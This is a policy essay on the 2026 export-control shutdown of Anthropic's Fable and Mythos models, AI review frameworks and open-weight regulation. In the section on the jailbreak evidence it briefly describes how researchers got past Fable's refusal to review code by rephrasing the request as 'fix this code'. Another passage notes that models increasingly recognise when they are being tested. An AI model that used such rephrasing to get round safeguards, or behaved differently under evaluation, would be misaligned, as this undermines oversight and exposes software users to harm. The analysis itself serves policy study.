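On June 9 Anthropic released two versions of a new hosted model. Claude Fable 5 was for general use and had safeguards to block help with cyberattacks. Claude Mythos 5 had fewer safeguards and went only to trusted Glasswing partners.

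Researchers at Amazon, a major investor in Anthropic, then reported a jailbreak, a way to get past a model's safeguards. A company source told Axios that officials called Anthropic at 1 p.m. on June 12 and gave it 90 minutes to take both models down (*How Amazon and the White House ended Anthropic's Fable*, 2026). Anthropic did not do so, and at 5:21 p.m. it received a letter from Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick.

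The blogger Zvi Mowshowitz quoted the letter, which Bloomberg had obtained, in *The Once And Future Fable #3*. The letter required a separate licence before Anthropic could export either model to any country or provide it to any foreign person, "wherever located". This covered foreigners living in the United States, including those who worked for Anthropic. The company had no reliable way to check users' nationality in real time, so it shut off both models for everyone that evening.

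Lutnick apparently intended to cut off Americans too. When Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, told him that the company could not keep the model available, Lutnick replied, "That's the point," according to a *Wall Street Journal* report that Mowshowitz quoted.

The administration and Anthropic disagree about most of what led to the letter. The administration's account below comes from unnamed officials, in FOX Business' *Trump admin says Anthropic's 'recklessness' triggered export controls on latest AI models*, Axios' *They screwed us* (2026) and a Politico report relayed by IAPP, an association of privacy professionals. Anthropic's account comes from sources close to the company and from its *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access to Fable 5* (2026).

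| Question | Administration officials | Anthropic |
|---|---|---|
| Had the government accepted the release? | Anthropic knew that a jailbreak could happen and released the model anyway | The government explicitly approved the release of Fable |
| How serious was the jailbreak? | It opened up the full cyber abilities of the more advanced model | It revealed a few minor, already known flaws, which other public models could also find |
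| Did Anthropic cooperate? | It brushed off their concerns, and Amodei was hard to reach | Its executives responded within 15 minutes, and it never refused to fix a problem |
| Was the letter necessary? | It was "a last resort after begging them for hours" | It was a misunderstanding, and the letter gave no details of the security concern |

The public evidence on the jailbreak mostly favours Anthropic. Katie Moussouris, a security executive who read Amazon's paper, said the researchers had used code with known flaws and code in which they had planted new ones. Fable refused to review the code for security problems but complied when asked to "fix this code". The researchers then turned its answers into test scripts through several manual steps.

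Anthropic later reported that older models found the same flaws. It said every model it tried, including Claude Haiku 4.5, one of its smaller models, could also produce the one demonstration of how to exploit a flaw. Anthropic stood to benefit from this result, but officials have published no technical evidence against it.

A better argument for caution is that the safeguards had failed, even if this failure was harmless. A similar prompt might have given the public some of the abilities that Anthropic had reserved for trusted partners. Mowshowitz suggested testing this by letting people use the technique on real software with unrepaired flaws, to see whether they could exploit more of them with Fable than with older models. The government could have run such a test before acting or soon afterwards.

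In the earlier inequality, s was close to 1 for what Amazon demonstrated and probably much lower for what officials feared. The letter also hurt defence by cutting off access to Mythos 5, whose users Anthropic had already selected, although the reported bypass concerned Fable's safeguards. Britain asked for an exemption but did not get one, even though its AI Security Institute had helped test Fable before release.

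### The power that Commerce used

The letter relied on the Export Control Reform Act of 2018. According to Mowshowitz, Lutnick invoked section 744.22 of the Commerce Department's export rules. That section restricts exports that might help military intelligence agencies in listed countries, such as China and Russia. The department can also tell an individual company that it needs a licence. Mowshowitz doubted that the section could justify a ban covering every foreigner.

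It is also unclear whether Anthropic was exporting anything, because people who use a hosted model receive its answers, not its weights. Commerce had advised companies since 2009 that providing computing power over the internet is not in itself an export. Khawam (2026) raised this question about the letter's legal basis in *How Export Controls Can—and Cannot—Reduce the Risks of Open-Weight Models*.

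No court has answered this question. Anthropic complied and negotiated, and Commerce lifted the controls 18 days later. A lawsuit would have been difficult because the 2018 Act exempts export decisions from the usual rules under which courts review agencies. Anthropic would probably have had to argue that Commerce had exceeded its powers or violated the Constitution. Mowshowitz thought that Anthropic would probably win if a judge reached those arguments, but that suing would end most hope of a political settlement.

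In February, in a separate dispute, the Pentagon had labelled Anthropic a "supply chain risk" after the company refused to drop contract limits on using its models for domestic mass surveillance and fully autonomous weapons. A federal judge had ruled that this was an unconstitutional abuse of executive power, according to the Brennan Center. The ruling did not concern export controls, but the dispute is one reason some critics suspected that the June letter was partly a punishment. Allies of the administration denied this.

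### The terms of the reversal

On June 26 the government let Anthropic restore Mythos 5 for some US organisations. It lifted the controls on both models on June 30, and Fable returned to users worldwide the next day. Anthropic's *Redeploying Fable 5* (2026) describes what the company did and promised:

- It trained a new filter that blocks Amazon's technique in more than 99 percent of cases. The filter also blocks more harmless requests during ordinary programming.
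- For models that significantly advance abilities relevant to national security, it will give the government early access to both the model and its safeguards.
- It will tell officials about significant jailbreaks and send them its reports on cyber threats before publishing them.
- It will provide staff and a large amount of computing power for joint research and government testing.

The company described these as commitments, and some continued earlier work with the government. The public record does not show which ones Commerce required. Enterprise AI World's *Anthropic Enables the Redeployment of Claude Fable 5 and Mythos 5* quotes Lutnick as saying that officials had worked with Anthropic to "analyze and approve Fable 5". An official would not normally speak of approving a product that a company was free to release.

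Anthropic also began drafting a common scale for jailbreaks with Amazon, Microsoft, Google and other companies. It would rate a jailbreak on how much it lets a user do beyond what existing tools allow, how many kinds of attack it helps with, how much work an attacker would still have to do, and how easily others could find the technique. On the evidence Anthropic published, Amazon's finding would have scored very low on the first measure. If a shared scale had existed on June 12, the two sides could have argued about something specific.

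### The limited release of GPT-5.6

OpenAI had planned to release its hosted model GPT-5.6 to everyone, but on June 26 it released the model only to a small group of partners, which it said was at the government's request. Its chief executive, Sam Altman, called this "bad news". On July 8 Axios reported that the administration had given OpenAI a "green light" for a broad launch, according to the Center for American Progress' *The Trump Administration Has Created a De Facto Licensing System*.

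Commerce is not known to have sent OpenAI a letter like the one Anthropic received. Accounts differ on how much control officials had over the partners. OpenAI said it had told the government about their participation, while Stratfor's *From Laissez-Faire to Licensing* (2026) said the government had vetted them.

The delay lasted 12 days, well under the 30 days in the order, although the review process did not yet exist. OpenAI could legally have refused, but it had just seen what happened to Anthropic. Satellite companies that "voluntarily" withheld war images that spring were in a similar position because they also depended on the officials making the request.

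### A framework that few people have read

On August 3 the White House said it had finished the voluntary framework, but it did not release the document, say how officials would measure a model's abilities or give a starting date (Wang, 2026, *White House finalizes voluntary AI testing framework, keeps details under wraps*). *A secret AI review framework is an incumbent advantage* (Stan, 2026) reported that some large AI companies had seen the text, but that officials had largely left open-source developers out of the preview. Companies that know the rules can prepare for a review while their models are still in training, which gives them an advantage over smaller rivals that have to guess what the rules are.

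There are reasons to keep part of the framework secret. A published list of tests could show attackers which abilities worry NSA most, and a developer could train a model to do badly on those tests. But these reasons do not apply to the basic procedure, such as who decides, how long a review may take and how a developer can object.

The nonprofit Protect Democracy sued for the records (Allen, 2026, *Uncovering the Trump administration's secret rules for AI model release*). In mid-September the government handed over 132 pages, which revealed very little, according to Marcus (2026, *Secret US AI evaluation framework has been partly revealed*). The two sides also agreed that month on producing documents. The Information's *Trump Administration Refuses to Release Information on AI Testing Framework* reported that the White House's cyber office still declined in early November to produce the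 key ones. No official version had appeared by early December.

In an October analysis for the legal publication Lawfare, Conner listed some questions that this leaves open, including who may see the framework and whether it stops companies from sharing their models with foreign governments. The second question matters to Britain, whose testers would be less useful if they could examine an American model only after its release.

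### Whether this is licensing

Conner called the result a "de facto" licensing system, and had made the case at greater length for the Center for American Progress, a left-leaning policy group. Conner argued that the government now influences what standards the most powerful models must meet, who gets them early and when the public can use them, and that although each step may be formally voluntary, the treatment of Anthropic works as a threat to every other developer. Conner warned that a president could secretly favour one company over another, or give one political party early access to a new model before an election.

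Critics with different politics reached much the same conclusion. The Foundation for American Innovation's *What Should Be Done* (2026) said the order had really created an involuntary system of advance approval. Saif Khan, a former Biden adviser, called the process "opaque, almost vibes-based", according to PYMNTS. Transformer's *Washington made a frontier AI model disappear* accepted that dangerous models might need licences but objected to an arbitrary system that acts after release. A week before the letter, Olaizola Rosenblat's *Trump Drew the Right Map for AI Oversight, but Stopped at the Trailhead* (2026) had criticised the order for not making its review mandatory.

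The administration can fairly answer that its order does not require developers to get a licence, that no law punishes them for skipping the review, and that officials should be able to act quickly when a safeguard fails. Most of these critics would accept the last point. Conner wrote that the action against Anthropic may have been legitimate, and Anthropic said in June that the government should be able to block unsafe releases through a transparent process set out in statute.

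"Licensing" accurately describes what happened to Anthropic, because the letter required a licence. The word fits GPT-5.6 less well, because the pressure in that case came from a request and a recent example. Two cases in one month also do not show how officials treat every new hosted model. The government does not publish how many models it has reviewed or delayed, so outsiders cannot tell whether the events of June were exceptional or became routine.

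### Open-weight models, American and Chinese

These controls depend on the developer being able to switch a model off, so they do not work on weights that people have already downloaded. Published weights also generally fall outside the export rules. Khawam argued that export controls can still reduce the risks of open-weight models, but only if they target the right chokepoints. Advanced chips are the obvious example, since developers need them to train large models and the United States already controls their export.

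The June order refers to "AI models" without distinguishing hosted from open-weight ones, so a developer planning to publish weights could in principle submit them for review. But that summer Digital Journal reported that the review would cover only closed models. American companies can therefore still publish weights without asking anyone, as the Commerce Department recommended in 2024. An article in Tech Policy Press argued that the review should also cover open-weight models. It opposed banning them but argued that their developers should not be exempt from reducing foreseeable risks.

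A government that wanted to stop an open-weight release would have to act before publication, while the export rules still applied to the weights. Commerce could try a letter like the one it sent Anthropic, but forbidding a company to publish would raise the First Amendment questions that courts left unsettled in the encryption cases. Vagle (2026), in *A First Amendment Approach to Regulating AI Model Weights*, considered it unclear whether weights are speech but still recommended building free-speech protections into any licensing system. Thorlin (2026), in *The Supreme Court's Open-Weight AI Regulation Gauntlet*, concluded that recent Supreme Court rulings leave the federal government only a narrow path to regulating open-weight models.

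Chinese companies publish many of the best open-weight models. Some administration officials suggested restricting these models in retaliation for alleged distillation (training a model on the answers of a rival's model). Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent said sanctions were "on the table", according to Lawfare. Nvidia, Microsoft, Meta and more than 230 other companies and organisations signed a letter against broad restrictions on open models. The restrictions and sanctions were still proposals when Lawfare described the dispute.

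Export controls are poorly suited to restricting Chinese weights, because they mainly govern what leaves the United States. Sanctions could forbid Americans to deal with a Chinese developer or to host its models. But the main sanctions statute does not let the President block the import of "informational materials", and in 2020 judges relied partly on that exception when they stopped Trump's first attempt to ban TikTok. Nobody has tested whether the exception covers model weights. Even a lawful ban would not affect users in other countries.

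The June letter shows how this gap can weaken controls on hosted models. One of the models that reproduced Amazon's demonstration was Kimi K2.7, from the Chinese company Moonshot AI, which publishes the weights of its Kimi models. While Fable was offline, the security expert Alex Stamos told The Verge that companies were signing backup contracts with foreign suppliers and installing open-weight models because they now saw relying on American AI as a political risk. As a result, a later order to an American company could reach fewer users.

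## Designing a security exception for AI models

Foreign open-weight models weakened the June order against Anthropic, much as foreign satellites had weakened American limits on images. Other lessons from the older cases are harder to apply because AI models differ from papers, images and datasets.

### How models differ from earlier subjects

The older cases show that it matters a great deal whether a release can be undone. Nobody can recall published weights, just as NIH could not retrieve genetic data that researchers had already downloaded, so a security exception for open weights has to apply before publication. A hosted model is more like UK Biobank's research platform, which the charity could close to everyone. Officials can therefore allow the release of a hosted model and respond to what they learn, although they cannot undo an attack that someone has already carried out with it.

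A model's abilities are also hard to measure. Testers can't judge a model by reading its weights, as NSA's experts could judge a cryptography paper by reading it. They have to give the model tasks, and a poor score may only mean that they failed to bring out its full ability. *How Far Behind the Frontier are Leading Open Weight Models on Cyber?*, a study by Britain's AI Security Institute, notes that its tests probably underestimated open-weight models slightly for this reason. *Frontier Open-Weight AI Risk Management Framework* (2026) adds that leading models increasingly recognise when someone is testing them, and that users can train a released model further. A dangerous ability may therefore appear only after release. The 1985 directive told officials to decide on secrecy before research began, but a model needs testing shortly before release and again whenever someone finds a way to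 make it perform better.

The publisher of an AI model is usually a company, so the government often has no grant or contract through which to set conditions. Satellite licensing is the closest precedent, but Congress authorized it by statute and has passed no similar law for AI models. Companies' claims about risk also need independent checking, because companies have a commercial interest in the rules. Those that sell chips or cloud computing gain when more people run open-weight models, while those that sell access to hosted models may lose customers.

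Finally, rivals catch up quickly. In mid-2026 AISI found that the best open-weight models were four to seven months behind the best closed ones at cyberattacks, down from six to ten months through most of 2025. GLM-5.2, the strongest open-weight model it tested, matched a four-month-old closed model on short tasks. On a simulated attack that would take a human expert about 20 hours, it matched one that was nearly seven months old. The first draft of the June order would have allowed a 90-day review, which would use up 43 to 75 percent of a four-to-seven-month lead. A 30-day review would use up 14 to 25 percent. AISI warned that open-weight models might not match the larger jumps of spring 2026 as quickly.

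### Marginal risk

Marginal risk is the harm that a release adds beyond what people could already do with existing models and other sources. It corresponds to p × H × (1 − s) in the inequality given earlier. OpenAI considered marginal risk when it assessed gpt-oss, an open-weight model, in 2025. *Estimating Worst-Case Frontier Risks of Open-Weight LLMs* (2025) explains that the company gave extra weight to this added harm because it could do so little after release. OpenAI compared gpt-oss with three Chinese open-weight models and with closed models.

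Governments have made a similar comparison. The Chinese company Moonshot AI released Kimi K3 as a hosted model on July 16, 2026, and planned to publish the weights by July 27. In the meantime, British and American government testers examined it. *UK AISI / CAISI Preliminary Assessment of Kimi K3's Cyber Capabilities* (2026) reports that the model performed significantly below the newest models with strong cyber abilities.

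That result is reassuring, but it does not settle the marginal risk, because the strongest hosted models have monitoring and safeguards that may keep an attacker from using them freely. A weaker model without those limits could still add risk. The better comparison is with the models an attacker can actually use, including downloadable ones and hosted ones whose safeguards are easy to bypass. An open-weight model that only matches a hosted one in capability could also make attacks much cheaper. On tasks that both models solved every time, AISI estimated that the open-weight DeepSeek V4-Pro cost $0.28 per task, against $12.50 for the closed Claude Opus 4.5.

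Suppose a company wants to publish the weights of a model that is good at finding and exploiting software flaws. If nobody else offered anything similar, each month of open release would cause 40 units of expected harm. Each month of withholding deprives people, mainly researchers and businesses that need their own copy, of 8 units of benefit. The table compares two situations, using invented numbers.

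| | An equal model is already downloadable | The model is a year ahead of any rival |
|---|---|---|
| Chance that an attacker gets the equivalent anyway (s) | 0.95 | 0.1 at first |
| Harm averted by a month of withholding | 40 × 0.05 = 2 | 40 × 0.9 = 36 |
| Benefit lost | 8 | 8 |
| Decision | Publish | Withhold for now |

Withholding stops being worthwhile when s reaches 0.8, because it then averts only 8 units of harm a month. If s rises steadily from 0.1 to 1 over the year, it passes 0.8 after a little more than nine months. So even when the company is a year ahead, the example supports a temporary restriction.

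The benefit also depends on substitutes. In the first case, if most users could switch to the equal model, withholding might reduce the benefit by less than 2 units a month, and would then be the better choice by this calculation. But very little would be at stake, and a government that starts from an open default should let the company publish.

A comparison with the latest available model can also miss gradual change. If each new release is 5 percent more dangerous than the last, each step looks small, but the danger doubles after about 15 releases. Testers should also compare each model with a fixed baseline, such as what people could do a year earlier.

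Nobody yet knows how large these effects are in practice. *Open Technical Problems in Open-Weight AI Model Risk Management* (2026) says it is unclear how much more risk open-weight models will pose than closed ones. The *Frontier Open-Weight AI Risk Management Framework* found that most evaluations do not systematically compare a new model with existing ones.

### Three positions

Some people want developers to stay free to release models unless someone demonstrates extra risk. Microsoft's *Open Weights and American AI Leadership* (2026), the industry letter against broad restrictions, argues that defenders need models as capable as the attackers' and that many independent teams can find and fix weaknesses in open ones. It also argues that relying on a few closed models would create single points of failure and leave critical technology with a few companies. Truth on the Market's *Open Models,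 Closed Minds* (2026) adds that companies providing access to models are often in the best position to stop misuse, so the government should drop export controls that do not work.

The main difficulty is that the demonstration may come too late. The letter acknowledges that developers cannot control weights after releasing them. The *International AI Safety Report 2025* found that people had already trained many open-weight models specifically to do harmful things or ignore safeguards. In a reply to the letter on Anthropic's website, Dario Amodei questioned whether broad access necessarily helps defenders more than attackers. He worried that a capable model might help someone make a pandemic virus quickly, while developing and distributing a defence would take years.

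Supporters of free release can answer that risk can be demonstrated without an attack. A test before release could show that a model can do something dangerous that no available model can. This is a good answer, but someone must run the test and have the power to act on the result, so the position becomes close to supporting a narrow exception.

Under a narrow exception, a developer may publish unless the government shows that a particular release would add serious risk. This keeps the burden off most developers. *Beyond the Binary* (Özcan, Petropoulos and Reddel, 2025) noted that one website hosted more than 200,000 text-generating models, far too many for officials to review individually. *Responsibility follows control*, on the blog dri.es, compares AI to road safety, where manufacturers, drivers and bars are each responsible for the decisions they control, and argues that the government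 should rarely block a release.

Critics have reason to fear that a narrow exception would grow. Defence contracting officers and companies applied the 7000 clause widely to unclassified research. Londono (2026) warned in *We're Setting Guardrails on AI, but What About the Government?* that the government's power to punish AI companies already has few clear limits. Defenders of the exception can reply that the 7000 clause had no test for refusing permission and no deadline, so a rule with both should be harder to abuse. The rule could also require officials to record every request to delay a model, but a company that wants government contracts may still agree to an unrecorded request.

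A stricter approach would require companies to get approval before releasing the most capable models. Mark and Scher (2025), in *Governing AI R&D*, compared this to US rules for aircraft, medicines and nuclear reactors, under which a company must show that its product is safe before selling or operating it. Requiring approval makes sense when a mistake could be catastrophic and the developer knows the product best. Amodei wants mandatory safety tests for all sufficiently capable models, open and closed. MacCarthy (2026), in *US Government's AI Risk Review Should Apply to Open Weight Models*, argued that mandatory reviews would be ineffective without a ban on dangerous models that fail them.

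The James Madison Institute objects that any such choke point will become a tool of political power. It prefers that companies voluntarily give government testers new models a few weeks before release. The events of June make the objection credible, but they also show that officials could already force a company to withdraw its models without a dedicated approval law. A statute with fixed criteria and court review might therefore leave them less room for favouritism.

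Supporters of approval also have to explain how it could stop foreign models. MacCarthy pointed out that people usually download weights from a platform such as Hugging Face or run them on rented servers, and US law can reach many of these services. A ban would make a dangerous model harder to get, which might stop many ordinary criminals, but it would be much less effective against a foreign government or a well-organised group. Amodei accepted that testing would have to be global and include China.

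If reviewers do nothing, a developer may publish under a narrow exception but has to wait under an approval system. This is the biggest practical difference between the two. In the worked example, waiting is justified only for models well ahead of what an attacker can already use.

### Choosing the terms

A rule needs a published threshold so that developers know whether it applies to them. Transformer criticised the action against Anthropic because it followed no agreed threshold or formal testing process. Officials could publish the abilities that concern them and the level of each that triggers a review, while keeping the test questions secret. The *Frontier Open-Weight AI Risk Management Framework* recommends the most thorough testing, outside audits and continued monitoring for open releases that exceed the best closed models. This is a useful starting point, but abilities that closed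 models offer only behind strong safeguards may need a lower threshold.

The joint test of Kimi K3 suggests that experienced testers can produce preliminary results within days, so a 30-day limit is reasonable for most models, provided the government has enough staff and computing power. If officials haven't answered by the deadline, the developer should be free to publish unless a court grants more time. Without that rule, officials could block a model by delaying their answer.

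Özcan and colleagues would put the burden of proof on developers, who would have to show credible evidence that they could manage the risks before publishing weights. The *Freedman* safeguards for speech put the burden on the government. A sensible compromise is to require the developer to provide the model and its test results, while the government has to prove that the release would add serious risk. Developers have the best information about their models, but they can't prove that nobody will ever find a dangerous use for one.

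An appeal should go to people outside the agency that wants to withhold the model. They would need technical expertise and clearance to see secret evidence, and a court should be able to review their decision. A quick appeal matters more for AI companies than it did for inventors under secrecy orders, because a company with a six-month lead could win its case only after its model is obsolete.

Restrictions should also expire. The rule could require an official to prove the case for a restriction again every 90 days, and could end the restriction automatically when an equivalent model becomes available to download. The 2020 satellite tiers already work somewhat like this. Officials would have to watch foreign releases more closely than NOAA watched the market for satellite images of Israel. A limit on those images set in 1998 lasted until 2020.

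Staged access can reduce the need for an outright ban. Nobel, Rozenshtein and Sharma (2026) argued that a system's components can be open to different degrees, so policymakers should not treat AI as simply "open" or "closed". A developer could first offer a hosted version to vetted defenders, then to the public, and publish the weights last. A host can let someone use a model without giving them a copy, whereas officials never found a workable way to share the details of the bird flu papers selectively. The vetting still has to be fair, since early access is commercially valuable. *America Needs an Off-Ramp Between Doing Nothing and Shutting AI Down* (Rasser, 2026) called for intermediate options, and staged access is one of the more practical ones.

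Finally, the government should publish how many models it reviewed, delayed and blocked, and how many decisions it later reversed. These figures would reveal little about any model's abilities but would show whether the exception had stayed narrow.

### The board that decides on software flaws

The US government already has a standing process for a similar choice. When an agency discovers a flaw in widely used software, it can tell the manufacturer, which can then repair it, or keep the flaw secret and use it for spying or law enforcement. Under the Vulnerabilities Equities Process (VEP), a board with members from ten departments and agencies weighs the two options. Its charter, published in November 2017, generally favours disclosure and lists four groups of considerations:

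- defence, including how many people use the product, how likely others are to find the flaw, how much harm they could do, and whether users would install a repair
- the flaw's value for intelligence, law enforcement and military operations
- the effect on American companies if people learned that the government had known about the flaw
- the effect on relations with other countries

The likelihood that others will find the flaw resembles s in the earlier inequality but has the opposite effect. The case for disclosing a flaw is stronger when others will probably find it, because users need protection, while the case for withholding a model is weaker when others will soon have an equal one.

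An AI board could copy several features of the VEP. The VEP's board includes the Commerce, Treasury and State Departments, so intelligence agencies do not decide alone. The charter also requires the board to reconsider every withheld flaw after a year, according to The Washington Times (2017). The first public figures suggest that these reviews matter. ODNI's *FY23 VEP Annual Report Unclassified Appendix*, from the office that oversees the intelligence agencies, reports that the government disclosed 39 flaws in fiscal 2023, ten of which were cases from earlier years that officials had reconsidered. An AI board would need to review its decisions more often than once a year.

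The public figures omit the number of flaws withheld, so the 39 disclosed flaws could be nearly all of those reviewed or a small fraction. Congress's intelligence committees receive a fuller classified report that includes how many flaws agencies submitted and how many they excluded from review. Zero Day's *U.S. Government Disclosed 39 Zero-Day Vulnerabilities in 2023, Per First-Ever Report* notes that loopholes let agencies keep some flaws out of the process. ODNI also said it did not know how many of the 39 flaws the manufacturers had fixed.

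Critics also warn that secrets can leak. The NSA had kept flaws in Microsoft's software for its own use before someone published them online. Criminals and other attackers used the flaws in 2017, and one attack, WannaCry, disrupted computers in more than 150 countries, including those of Britain's National Health Service. A board for AI models would face a similar problem because withheld weights can be stolen. The board should assess how well the developer can protect the weights before assuming that withholding them will prevent harm.

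Unlike the VEP, an AI board would need to hear from the developer whose work it restricts. The VEP decides what to do with information the government already holds, so it has no outside publisher to consult. An AI developer should be able to see as much of the board's evidence as possible and answer it.

### Are weights speech?

How far a law could restrict open-weight releases depends partly on whether the First Amendment protects weights. Rozenshtein argued in *There Is No General First Amendment Right to Distribute Machine-Learning Model Weights* (2024) that people use source code to express ideas to one another, whereas weights mainly serve as instructions for a machine. Mark and Scher largely agreed. They compared weights to compiled code, which the Ninth Circuit's ruling for Bernstein did not cover, and noted that engineers do not discuss a model's trillions of parameters one by one.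 But they thought the First Amendment probably protects training algorithms, which people write, read and discuss.

Others see a stronger claim to First Amendment protection. An article in Lawfare argued that language models are "pure speech" because they model expressive activity, so restrictions on them should face the strictest constitutional test. Barthold (2026), in *AI + 1A*, relied on the public's right to receive information and a developer's right to make editorial choices, such as selecting training data. Lawfare's *AI Safety Laws Are Not (Necessarily) a First Amendment Problem* takes a middle view, arguing that a model's answers are poorly described as communication between people but that some laws about weights could still be unconstitutional.

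A February 2026 ruling suggests that courts will look closely at the facts. In Defense Distributed's dispute with New Jersey over files for 3D-printed guns, the Third Circuit held that code can be protected speech but that the company had not shown that its files were expressive, as Bloomberg Law's *Ghost Gun Coding-as-Speech Loss Holds Line on Tech Regulation* (2026) reports. An AI developer might likewise have to show what its weights communicate. The argument that weights are functional is stronger when officials fear that a model will break into computers by itself than when they object to the information in its answers, because a restriction aimed at that information looks more like a restriction on content.

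Mark and Scher thought that an approval system with proper procedures could survive even if weights are speech. They thought a law that made AI research secret would be much harder to defend, because courts would presume it unconstitutional and the government would have to show a direct, immediate and irreparable threat. Vagle's advice to include speech protections in any licensing system is therefore sensible, whether or not courts eventually decide that weights are speech.

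A general licensing system would almost certainly also need Congress. Just Security argued that the June order could not have created one without a statute, and that courts would quickly stop an attempt. Mark and Scher reached the same conclusion from the major questions doctrine, under which an agency needs clear permission from Congress to decide matters of great economic and political importance. The 2018 export law lets Commerce control exports, but it is a poor basis for deciding which models Americans may publish at home.

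Mark and Scher also warned that an agency might write rules too slowly to keep up with AI. Congress could reduce this risk by setting the procedure and the developer's rights in the statute and letting the agency update only the tests and thresholds.
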